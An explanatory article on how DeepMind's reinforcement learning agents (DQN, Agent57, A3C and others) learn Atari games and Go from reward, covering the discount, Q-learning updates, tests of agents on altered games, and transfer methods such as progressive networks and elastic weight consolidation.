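# DeepMind's reinforcement learning agents: how they learn skills from reward, and whether what they learn transfers to new tasks

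## How an agent learns from reward, and what intuition and transfer mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, with a numerical reward measuring its success. DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 and owned by Google since 2014, centred its research on this method. Its programs have learned to play Atari video games, Go, chess, robot football and Minecraft. Their makers often describe them as having something like intuition, and as learning in a general way that should carry over to new tasks. Whether these descriptions are true depends on what the words mean and on what happens inside such a program when it learns.

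### The loop of observation, action and reward

The agent is the program that makes decisions, and its environment is everything it deals with, such as a video game, a Go board, or a room with a robot in it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, described how the two interact in a lecture at the University of Oxford (2016). The agent receives an observation and responds with an action. The action may change the environment, which produces a new observation, and the cycle repeats. After each action, the agent also receives a number called a reward.

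In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player slides a bat along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick position, and the reward is the number of points just added to the score, which is usually zero.

The agent chooses actions using its policy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. Many policies assign each action a probability instead of selecting a single one, so the agent keeps trying actions it does not currently rate highest.

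A policy that always grabs the largest immediate reward can be a poor one. Agents therefore aim at the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode (one game, say), with later rewards usually counting for less. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) gives the usual formula:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma \, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one action leads to rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 4 over the next four steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The return is 1 + 0 + 0 + (0.9³ × 4) = 3.916. Another action that brings a reward of 2 immediately and nothing afterwards has a return of 2, so the first action is better. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 instead, the first action's return drops to 1 + (0.125 × 4) = 1.5, and the second action is better. The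 choice of discount can therefore change which action is best, even when the game stays the same.

An agent cannot see its future rewards, so it has to estimate them. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a state as the return the agent can expect from that state onwards, given its policy. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect from taking it and then following the policy. If the patient action above succeeds only half the time, and otherwise the ball slips past after the first point, its value is the average of 3.916 and 1, or 2.458, which is still more than 2.

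The agent can also use the formula to learn such estimates before the game is over. The return from the current step equals the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step. The estimate for the current step should therefore equal that reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next step. When it doesn't, the agent moves the current estimate towards that sum. Q-learning, the method used in DeepMind's Atari player, works this way.

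Go and Atari have too many situations to list in a table of values, so DeepMind's agents use neural networks to represent their policies and value functions. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a screen image into an output such as a value for each action. Training compares that output with a target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

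Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next, and use it to plan or practise. Others choose actions directly from what they observe. Hassabis described the early Atari agents this way, as "stimulus response" systems without much long-term planning.

### What people write and what the agent learns

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example of the older way to build a game-playing program. It searched through enormous numbers of possible move sequences and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side is ahead. Experts wrote and tuned that formula by hand. The simplest version adds up the value of each side's pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A serious version also includes factors such as king safety, and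 someone has to decide how much each one matters.

Nobody managed to do this for Go. The stones are all alike, so there is no material to count, and Hassabis told his Oxford audience that people had thought it impossible to write an evaluation function for Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, uses a value network instead. The network learned to predict the winner by training on positions from games whose results DeepMind already had. It does the same job as Deep Blue's formula, but no expert chose or justified its weights.

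Hassabis pointed out that Deep Blue could not even play noughts and crosses without complete reprogramming. AlphaGo's trained networks are also limited to one game. They take a Go board as input and have learned only about Go, so they could not play noughts and crosses either. AlphaGo's advantage is in its learning procedure, which DeepMind could run again on another game instead of writing a new evaluation by hand.

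In the same lecture, Hassabis described the company's algorithms as "not pre-programmed or handcrafted in any way". This is a fair description of the agents' behaviour, but it is too strong for the system as a whole. For the Atari games, people chose the score as the reward, decided which joystick moves the agent could make, and gave it the screen but none of the game's internal variables. Hassabis himself stressed this last restriction, saying that an agent with access to hidden game data would be cheating. People also designed the network, wrote the learning algorithm and set its constants, including the discount.

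Games usually supplied a simulator too. They attracted DeepMind partly because they generate unlimited training data, run in thousands of copies at once and often come with a score. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis names three things that make a problem suitable for present methods: a vast space of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. A commercial video game comes with most of this, but for a kitchen or a hospital, someone would have to build much of it first.

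### What "intuition" can mean

Hassabis said in 2016 that great Go players often explain a move by saying it "felt right", whereas chess players explain their calculation. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks to handle this intuitive part of the game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page describes a policy network, which selects the next move, and a value network, which predicts the winner.

Herbert Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, observed that people speak of intuition when an expert answers quickly and cannot describe the reasoning behind the answer. He explained that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, which supplies the answer. Intuition, he wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." People recognise a friend in the same way, without being able to list the features they relied on.

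Simon's evidence came from chess, which is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's contrast between the two games. A chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once has hardly any time to look ahead and picks moves almost wholly by recognition, yet by Simon's account plays only a little worse than in a tournament. So chess masters rely heavily on intuition too, and perhaps just find it easier to justify a move with calculation when asked. A similar experiment with game programs would be to switch off the search and measure how much of their strength remains when the network chooses moves by itself.

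The Go professional Michael Redmond came to a view much like Simon's. *Michael Redmond on Intuition* transcribes remarks he made while commentating on the third game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. He said that when he was young he thought of intuition as a god-given inspiration, but that he now thought of it as a "half-memory", something a player knows without knowing why.

Recognition can go wrong, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains when. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors in intuitive judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and other professionals, but they found that they agreed on most points. Skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them, which includes good feedback. Nurses in a neonatal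 ward could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests did, because early signs exist and the nurses had seen many infants. Stock traders lack such cues, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict its performance.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Confidence doesn't help people tell good intuitions from bad ones either, because both feel the same to the person who has them.

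By these standards, a board game is close to an ideal environment for learning. The rules stay fixed, the result is beyond dispute, and a program can play millions of games. Kahneman and Klein count chess among the few activities in which a master meets no genuinely new challenges. Feedback in Go comes late, after perhaps two hundred moves, but a value function is designed to bridge that delay. This argument gives no reason to trust what the program has learned once the regularities change. A network will output a value even for a position unlike anything in its training, and the value alone doesn't show that the position is unfamiliar.

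Hassabis's more recent account is close to Simon's. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that intuition "is not magic" and calls it implicit knowledge that the brain acquires through experience. He explains that AlphaGo learned a model of plausible moves, so it had to search only the most promising lines. The networks quickly estimate which moves are plausible and who is ahead, and a separate search then works through the consequences. Simon's account fits the networks' quick estimates.

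From here on, "learned intuition" means a judgement of a situation that a trained network produces in one pass, without search. The judgement can be wrong, and the term doesn't imply conscious experience. It also doesn't imply that the network uses Simon's mechanism. He modelled recognition as a store of if-then rules, and nobody writes such rules into a neural network.

### What "transfer" can mean, and how to measure it

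Skill at one task often doesn't extend to a related one. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much less so with signs of fraud. In machine learning, transfer means using something from one task on another, and researchers apply the word to achievements of very different difficulty.

The least demanding kind of generality is reusing the method. Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that DeepMind trained separate agents for 50 Atari games and reached human-level performance in almost half of them. Hassabis, in the University of Oxford lecture, spoke of "the same system" playing game after game. The two statements agree only if "system" means the code and its settings, because each agent learned only its own game and the others used nothing it had learned. The measure of this kind of generality is the number of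 tasks on which the method works without retuning.

Zero-shot transfer is much more demanding, because a trained agent has to succeed without practice at a task that researchers kept out of its training. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, argues that some mismatch between training and use is inevitable wherever people must learn a simulator from existing data, because the simulator can only be approximately right. The difficulty depends on how far the new task is from the training tasks. In one of Jeen's experiments, agents trained in simulations with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values. They were then tested at 1.0, which falls between the training values, and at 2.0, which falls outside them. Both tasks were unseen, but an agent could succeed at 1.0 by interpolating, while 2.0 required it to extrapolate.

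Fine-tuning continues training on the new task, starting from the old weights. During in-context adaptation, the weights stay fixed, and the agent's behaviour improves within a few attempts as the network's memory fills with what has just happened. Researchers can measure this adaptation by comparing the first attempt at a task with later ones, then repeating the test with the memory wiped between attempts. If the agent still improves with its memory wiped, memory across attempts was not the cause.

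With fine-tuning, a comparison of scores before and after shows very little, since most agents improve with practice. The right baseline is an agent of the same design that starts from scratch on the new task and gets the same amount of practice there. Some invented scores show why the length of the comparison matters as well:

| Agent | No practice | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
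| Trained earlier on another game | 140 | 200 | 205 |
| Starts from scratch | 20 | 90 | 220 |

Before practicing the new game, the experienced agent scores 60% of the way from an untrained agent's 20 to the 220 that full training reaches. After a million steps of practice, it leads an agent that started untrained by 110 points. After ten million, it trails by 15, so the earlier training has become a handicap, which is called negative transfer. A researcher could therefore conclude that the earlier training helped or hurt, depending on when they stopped the comparison. The earlier training also took time and computation, which a head start on one new game may not justify.

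In an experiment in Jeen's appendix, agents first learned from a small, low-quality dataset and then continued on a larger, better one. After 250,000 further learning steps, they performed no better than agents that had learned from scratch, and Jeen concluded that retraining was the better strategy for the time being. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the data changed but the kind of task did not, and the result covers only one family of methods. It is still a good reason to include agents trained from scratch as a baseline. A careful test also measures performance on the old task afterwards, because training on a new task can erase the earlier skill, which researchers call forgetting.

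Apparent transfer can also come from human data rather than from an earlier task. Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo learned first from games between human experts and then from games against itself. Some of its learned intuition was therefore a compressed record of the experts' experience. When an agent trained this way handles something new well, its success may come from its own practice or from the human data, and training another agent without that data would help distinguish the two.

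## DQN: learning Atari games from the screen and the score

DQN (deep Q-network) is DeepMind's agent for playing games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. It learned from its own practice, without any human games to copy. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the agent, with results on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) tested a larger version on 49 games.

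### From the screen to a joystick move

The console draws 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. Fixed code prepares these frames for the network. It first combines each frame with the one before, keeping the higher value of each pixel, because the console can draw only a few moving objects at once and some games show them on alternate frames. It then converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the last four prepared pictures together, since a single picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

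The network is convolutional: its early layers slide small filters over the picture and respond to the same pattern wherever it appears. Training sets the weights of these filters, so nobody has to program in what a ball or a bat looks like. The 2015 version has three convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 512 units that combines their results. The last layer has one output for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 in total.

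Each output is the Q-value of one action, an estimate of the return from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. DQN normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. It chooses this action without any search, relying entirely on the learned estimates.

### How one update works

The weights start out random, so the first Q-values mean nothing. Q-learning improves them one experience at a time. An experience consists of a situation $s$, the action $a$ that the agent took, the reward $r$ that followed and the next situation $s'$. From these the algorithm computes a target:

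$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

The last term is the highest Q-value among the actions $a'$ available in the next situation. The hat on the Q marks an older copy of the network. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the game has ended, the target $y$ is just $r$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a))^2$.

Suppose DQN moves the bat in Breakout and the ball knocks out a brick, earning a reward of 1. On the next screen, the older copy of the network gives "left" a value of 4.0, "stay" 5.0 and "right" 4.6. The target is 1 + (0.99 × 5.0) = 5.95. If the current network gave the original move a value of 5.20, the error is 0.75. With a table of values and a step size of 0.1, the new entry would be 5.20 + (0.1 × 0.75) = 5.275. DQN has no table, so it changes its weights slightly to bring the output closer to 5.95.

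Changing the weights also changes the Q-values of other situations, which makes learning unstable. The next screen usually looks much like the current one, so raising the value of one tends to raise the value of the other. That raises the target too, which can push the estimate up again. The older copy, called the target network, prevents much of this because it stays fixed for a while. Daley and Amato (2021), who rebuilt DQN for desktop computers in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, updated it every 10,000 steps. The 2013 version of DQN had no separate target network.

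Both versions use experience replay. DQN stores its latest million experiences and trains on random batches of 32 instead of on whatever has just happened. Without replay, it would train on successive frames that are nearly identical, and an agent that favours the left side of the screen would train almost entirely on what happens there. Replay mixes old and new situations and lets the network learn from the same experience many times. Kumaran and Hassabis report in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off.

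At the start of training, all of DQN's actions are random, so that it explores. The random share falls to 10% over the first million frames and stays there. Q-learning can learn from these random moves because its target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent did next.

### What DeepMind set by hand

Mnih and colleagues did not tell DQN the rules of the games or what each joystick action does, but they made several choices that shaped its learning. One was to clip every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so that the same learning rate would suit games with very different scores. As a result, DQN could not tell a large bonus from a small one. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports results for a later variant that rescaled its targets instead of clipping the rewards. The change helped in some games and hurt in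 others. The score in Centipede rose from 5,409 to 49,066, but the score in Battle Zone fell from 31,700 to 8,220.

DQN also chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it until the next choice, which let it play about four times as many games for the same computation. In Space Invaders, this made the lasers invisible because they blinked in time with the skipped frames, so the 2013 version used every third frame for that game. The 2015 version used every fourth frame for all games. In games that display a life counter, it also treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training.

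The team chose the remaining settings through an informal search on five games, then kept them fixed for the other 44, so the results on those 44 are better evidence that the method is general.

### The test on 49 games

DeepMind used the same architecture and settings for all 49 separately trained networks. Training on one game took the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play. For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes, without sound. DQN's score appears as a percentage on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

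$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more of the human tester's score as comparable to a human, and DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games. It matched or beat the tester's score in 23, based on a count of the scores that Daley and Amato reproduce. These two thresholds explain why DeepMind could describe the same agent as reaching human level in "more than half" of the games and in "almost half". DQN also beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods in 43 games, although those methods used more hand-built knowledge about Atari graphics.

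| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 122% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
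| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The largest percentages are somewhat misleading. In Video Pinball, the tester barely beat random play, so the scale divides DQN's lead over random play by a very small number. DQN's actual score was about two and a half times the tester's.

DQN's most famous behaviour came in Breakout, where it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and destroy many bricks by itself. Mnih and colleagues show the network's predicted value rising before the ball gets through, from about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks to about 21 when it is about to break through. The value exceeds 23 once the ball is behind the wall. Nobody programmed this strategy, and DQN does no planning during play. A likely explanation is that the ball got through by accident early in training, and the updates then passed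 the resulting rewards back, step by step, to the moves that had opened the gap.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated it

That process needs at least one reward to start from. In Montezuma's Revenge, set in an underground temple, the player has to get past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to fetch a key before scoring anything. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, note that such games may require hundreds of actions before the first positive reward. Even if a random player had a 50% chance of choosing acceptably at each of 100 steps, it would get through all of them only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Until DQN reaches the key, every reward it receives is zero, so its Q-values provide no basis for preferring any action.

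In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) tested a way around this by starting training episodes from positions that human players had reached. This substantially improved results on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Starting closer to a reward let the agents learn more, but people had already done part of the exploring.

Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, didn't need human starting points. It was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, had managed 51. Agent57 adds an internal reward for novelty to the game's own reward:

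$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{game}} + \beta \, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

The novelty reward is high when an observation differs from those stored in the current episode, and it declines as observations become familiar over all of training. An agent can therefore learn to reach unfamiliar parts of the temple while its score is still zero. Agent57 learns 32 policies with different values of $\beta$ and different discount factors, and a controller more often selects the policies that have recently scored well.

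The discounts matter for games with late rewards, such as Skiing, where the reward arrives only at the end of the run. With DQN's discount of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, compared with 95% with Agent57's highest discount, 0.9999.

Agent57 played each game for 90 billion frames, or about 47 years of continuous play, to reach the scores listed in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). In Alien, it scored only 3,094 after its first billion frames and 252,890 by the end. A later agent, MEME, scored 41,049 in the same game after 200 million frames, well above the human benchmark of roughly 7,000. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may understate what people can achieve.

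Agent57 still trained anew for each game, so only the method carried over from one to the next.

### Testing the same agent on an altered game

Agents are trained and tested on the same version of a game, so a high score doesn't show what they have learned about it. To find out, researchers have changed the games in small ways after training.

The mildest change is to start the game from a different position. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares DQN's scores from the usual start with those from positions taken from human play. In Alien, DQN fell from 43% of the human level to 7%, and in Asterix from 70% to just below zero, which is worse than random play. The size of the drop varied a lot between games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), DQN's game score fell from 401 to 304 in Breakout but hardly changed in Assault. DQN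 had up to 30 minutes per game from the human positions instead of the usual five, so a lack of time cannot explain the lower scores. In some games, its skill evidently depended on reaching situations it had already practised.

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious changed the layout of Breakout and tested A3C rather than DQN. A3C is a later DeepMind agent that also learns directly from the screen. After training on an ordinary layout, it averaged 0.6 points when they moved the bat up by a few pixels, and 9.6 when they put a wall in the middle of the screen. Their Schema Network averaged 41.4 and 35.2 on the same changes without practising either. It learned rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and used them to plan.

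This is limited evidence against A3C, which trained for only 200,000 frames. The paper also gives no score for A3C on the ordinary layout, so the size of its drop is unknown. The Schema Network also received a list of objects and their parts from a separate vision system. When the researchers gave A3C similar information as extra input, its score with the moved bat rose to 11.1, but its score with the wall changed little. The experiment is good evidence for the value of learning how objects interact, but it doesn't show how an agent could discover those objects from pixels.

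In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN on alternative modes that the original Atari designers had built into four games. They trained agents for 50 million frames on the ordinary mode, then tested them on other modes without further practice. They also tried regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, by penalising large weights and switching off random units during training. Finally, they fine-tuned the agents for another 50 million frames on the new mode and compared them with agents that had trained only on that mode.

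| Altered game | No practice | No practice, regularised | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 926 | 1,034 |
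| H.E.R.O., starts at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 497 | 4,105 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and moving up while avoiding cars would work in every mode. DQN, trained on the ordinary game, had evidently learned something narrower, because it scored 0.2 in a mode with more and faster traffic, where repeating the single best action throughout the game scored 5.0. During training, its score in this mode first rose and then fell, a typical sign of overfitting.

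Regularisation helped only a little when the agents had no chance to practise, and it made the results in Breakout worse. It helped much more with fine-tuning. In H.E.R.O., ordinary fine-tuning showed negative transfer: the agent ended at 497 points, while one that started from scratch reached 1,425. With regularisation, the fine-tuned agent reached 4,105. But these results varied widely across only five runs, and agents that trained from scratch for 100 million frames reached 5,027. DQN's weights could therefore be useful in a related game even when its policy failed there, but this depended on how the agent was first trained.

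Some of these modes are harder than the originals, so lower scores are partly expected. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. In one version of Freeway the cars stand still, and one version of Kangaroo has no enemies.

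HackAtari's Pong test gives the clearest example of agents relying on a shortcut. The computer opponent moves its bat up and down with the ball, so the bat's position reveals the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents learned to use the opponent's bat as a guide. HackAtari freezes that bat whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, which removes the clue without making the shot any harder. Agents that relied on the clue then played worse. Maps of the parts of the screen that influence these agents highlight the ball and both bats, so someone looking at the maps could easily conclude that the agents were following the ball.

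Blüml and colleagues also asked about 130 people to play one of 15 games and then an altered version of it. People scored higher on 13 of the altered games and lower on two. DQN and other agents lost much of their score on most of the altered games. In Amidar, DQN fell from 867 points to 71 when the player's figure became a paint roller. IMPALA, a DeepMind agent with a larger network, was a partial exception. Its average stayed above the human benchmark across a wider set of changes, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people played.

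The comparison with people is imperfect because participants always played the altered game last, for 15 minutes, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were fixed. Some of the human improvement may therefore have come from extra practice. That doesn't explain the stronger result, which is that the agents got worse at easier games. *JAXtari* (2026), a set of editable Atari-style games, still describes failure under small changes as a central challenge.

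### Lake's objection and the replies

In 2017 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman used DQN as a main example in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, and objected that it needed far too much practice. DQN had 38 days of play per game, more than 450 times the tester's two hours, but reached only 6% of the human level in Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. They argued that people learn faster because they already know that objects persist and move along continuous paths, and use this knowledge to work out how a game functions. A person who has learned Frostbite can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing as close as possible to 100 points, but DQN would have to train again because its Q-values apply to only one goal.

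One reply is that the comparison isn't a fair test of learning speed, because the tester had a lifetime of experience before playing. Kumaran and Hassabis had already said that people learn Breakout quickly because they know how a ball bounces off a wall. DQN was meant to test what an agent could learn without that knowledge. This defence of the experiment is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts Lake's point that something useful is missing. A DeepMind group led by Matthew Botvinick replied in the same journal that agents do need internal models of the world, but should learn them with as little human design as possible.

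Later agents have weakened the complaint about practice. A common test called Atari 100k allows only 100,000 decisions per game, a little under two hours of play. In 2021 EfficientZero, an agent based on MuZero, passed the human level on the median game under this limit. The complaint about objects has held up better. Several recent agents need less real play because they practise inside a learned world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five of these models and found that in longer predictions, the ball or the player's bat could vanish, or the ball could reverse direction for no reason. The tests used only one training run per agent, but they show that an agent can play Pong well even when its world model does not predict the ball reliably.

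Giving agents the positions and types of objects instead of raw pixels helps, though less than Lake's argument might suggest. When Blüml and colleagues tested such agents, changes of colour hardly affected them, but they still lost much of their score on most changes to the gameplay. An agent that knows where the objects are can evidently still learn the wrong rule for responding to them.

Another way to supply the missing knowledge is to use a model trained on human text and images. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on seven Atari games with sparse rewards, without training it on them. In Freeway it scored 21, against 29.6 for a human. Across the seven games it often reasoned well about what to do but carried out the movements poorly. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are little guide to the limits of current ones. *AtariBench*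 (2026) tests models of this kind and warns that a short instruction to survive can change both how they play and what they score. Such a model can take a new goal in words, which DQN could not, but its score then depends partly on the wording.

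## Attempts to carry learning from one Atari game to another

DQN trained a new network for every Atari game, so nothing learned in Pong could help in Breakout. Over the next few years, DeepMind researchers tried to train a single network to play many games. They also hoped that practice at one game would make the next one easier to learn. A network can learn many games without any of them helping it learn another. Testing it on each game after training is enough to show that it can play them all, but showing that one game helped with another also requires a comparison with a network that learned the second game from scratch.

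### Why retraining erases the earlier game

The obvious way to reuse a trained network is to fine-tune it on the next game, but this also changes its Q-values for the first game. The same weights produce the Q-values for both games, and training adjusts them to reduce the error only on the second. DQN's replay memory does little to prevent this, because experiences from the new game soon replace the old ones.

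Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, measured forgetting by training DeepMind agents on sequences of ten Atari games. They capped the score in each game at 1, the human level, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1, because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time.

A network doesn't forget games when it alternates between all of them during training, because the updates then reflect every game. But this requires continued access to the old games, or a store of old experience that grows with each new game.

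### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, prevented forgetting by never changing the old weights. They started with an ordinary network, which they called a column, and trained it on one game. They then froze its weights and added a second column with random weights for the next game. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer below it, both from its own column and from the old one:

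$$h_i^{\text{new}} = f\big(W_i \, h_{i-1}^{\text{new}} + U_i \, h_{i-1}^{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{\text{new}}$ and $h_i^{\text{old}}$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the new and old columns, and the function $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights $W$ connect layers within the new column, while the weights $U$ are sideways connections from the old one. With several old columns, each adds a $U$ term. Training on the new game adjusts only $W$ and $U$. The new column can use the old column's features through $U$, such as a filter that picks out a moving ball, and training can reduce the influence of features that are useless in the new game.

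The columns were A3C agents, which learn a policy and a value function. Rusu and colleagues trained them first on Pong, River Raid or Seaquest, and then on one of 12 other games. They also tested altered versions of Pong with added noise, different colours, or a flipped or zoomed picture. They measured the average score over the whole of training on the new game, so an agent could do well by learning quickly as well as by ending with a high score. A network that learned the new game from scratch counts as 100%:

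| Agent | Altered Pong, mean | Altered Pong, median | Different games, mean | Different games, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 35% | 7% | 41% | 21% |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 181% | 160% | 133% | 110% |
| Two columns, first one random | 134% | 131% | 96% | 95% |
| Two columns | 209% | 169% | 132% | 112% |
| Three columns | 222% | 183% | 140% | 111% |
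| Four columns | – | – | 141% | 116% |

Earlier training clearly helped with altered versions of Pong. Between different games, the typical benefit was only about 10%, and the means are higher because a few games gained much more. The agent with a random, untrained first column was the same size but did no better than an agent starting from scratch, so the two-column network's extra size doesn't explain its advantage.

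Fine-tuning all layers did about as well as a two-column progressive network when the agent moved to a different game, although it erased what the agent had learned about the first one. Progressive networks helped more consistently. They improved learning in 8 of the 12 new games and hurt it in two, while fine-tuning helped in only five. When the agent went from Seaquest, a submarine game, to Gopher, where the player protects a garden, fine-tuning did worse than starting from scratch, but the progressive network did not. Training on River Raid and Pong as well as Seaquest considerably increased the benefit in Boxing.

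These percentages don't count the practice on the earlier games. They also come from the best three of 25 runs with different random settings, so they show how the method performs when it works well. The design also has practical drawbacks, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of games and someone has to tell the network which column to use. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used a smaller share of their capacity, which suggests that those columns might not need to be as large.

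### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept a single network of fixed size and made the weights that mattered most for earlier games harder to change. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new game's error:

$$E_{\text{total}} = E_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, \big(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

$E_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new game, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $w_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value after training on the old game. $F_i$ estimates how much the network's output on the old game depends on weight $i$, and is taken from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect performance on the old game. Each weight is pulled back towards its old value as if by a spring, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

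Suppose a network has just two weights, both equal to 1 after the old game, and the error on the new game is the squared difference between their sum and 4. Ordinary training raises both weights to 2. If $F$ is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, and $\lambda$ is 1, training with the penalty ends at about 1.02 and 2.89. Nearly all the change is in the less important weight. The sum is 3.91 rather than 4, so a small error remains on the new game.

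For the ten-game sequences, Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew games at random from 19 that DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. The agent trained on them in random order and returned to each several times. The penalty began to protect a game once the agent had played it for 20 million frames. Agents with the penalty learned to play several games, but their total score remained below that of ten separate DQNs.

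Besides the penalty, the system had a network with about four times as many weights as DQN, a separate replay memory and a small set of separate weights for each game, and a model that recognised the current game from the screen. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved the results only modestly, so the recognition model evidently worked well.

To find out why the agent fell short of separate DQNs, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained agents. Noise lowered the score less when they concentrated it on weights that the Fisher estimate rated as unimportant. But the score still fell when they limited the noise to changes that, according to the estimate, should have had no effect. The estimate therefore understated the importance of some weights, and the penalty left them free to change.

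In later tests on handwritten digits, the results depended heavily on the tasks. Wen and Itti (2018), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting problem by weight consolidation and long-term memory*, trained a network on the digits 0 to 2, then 4 to 6, then 7 to 9. With elastic weight consolidation, its accuracy on the first group fell from 99.24% to 41.02%, only slightly better than the 32.95% after ordinary training. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title as the original paper, used shuffled or rotated digit images instead. They confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, but found that it makes the network learn new tasks slightly less efficiently.

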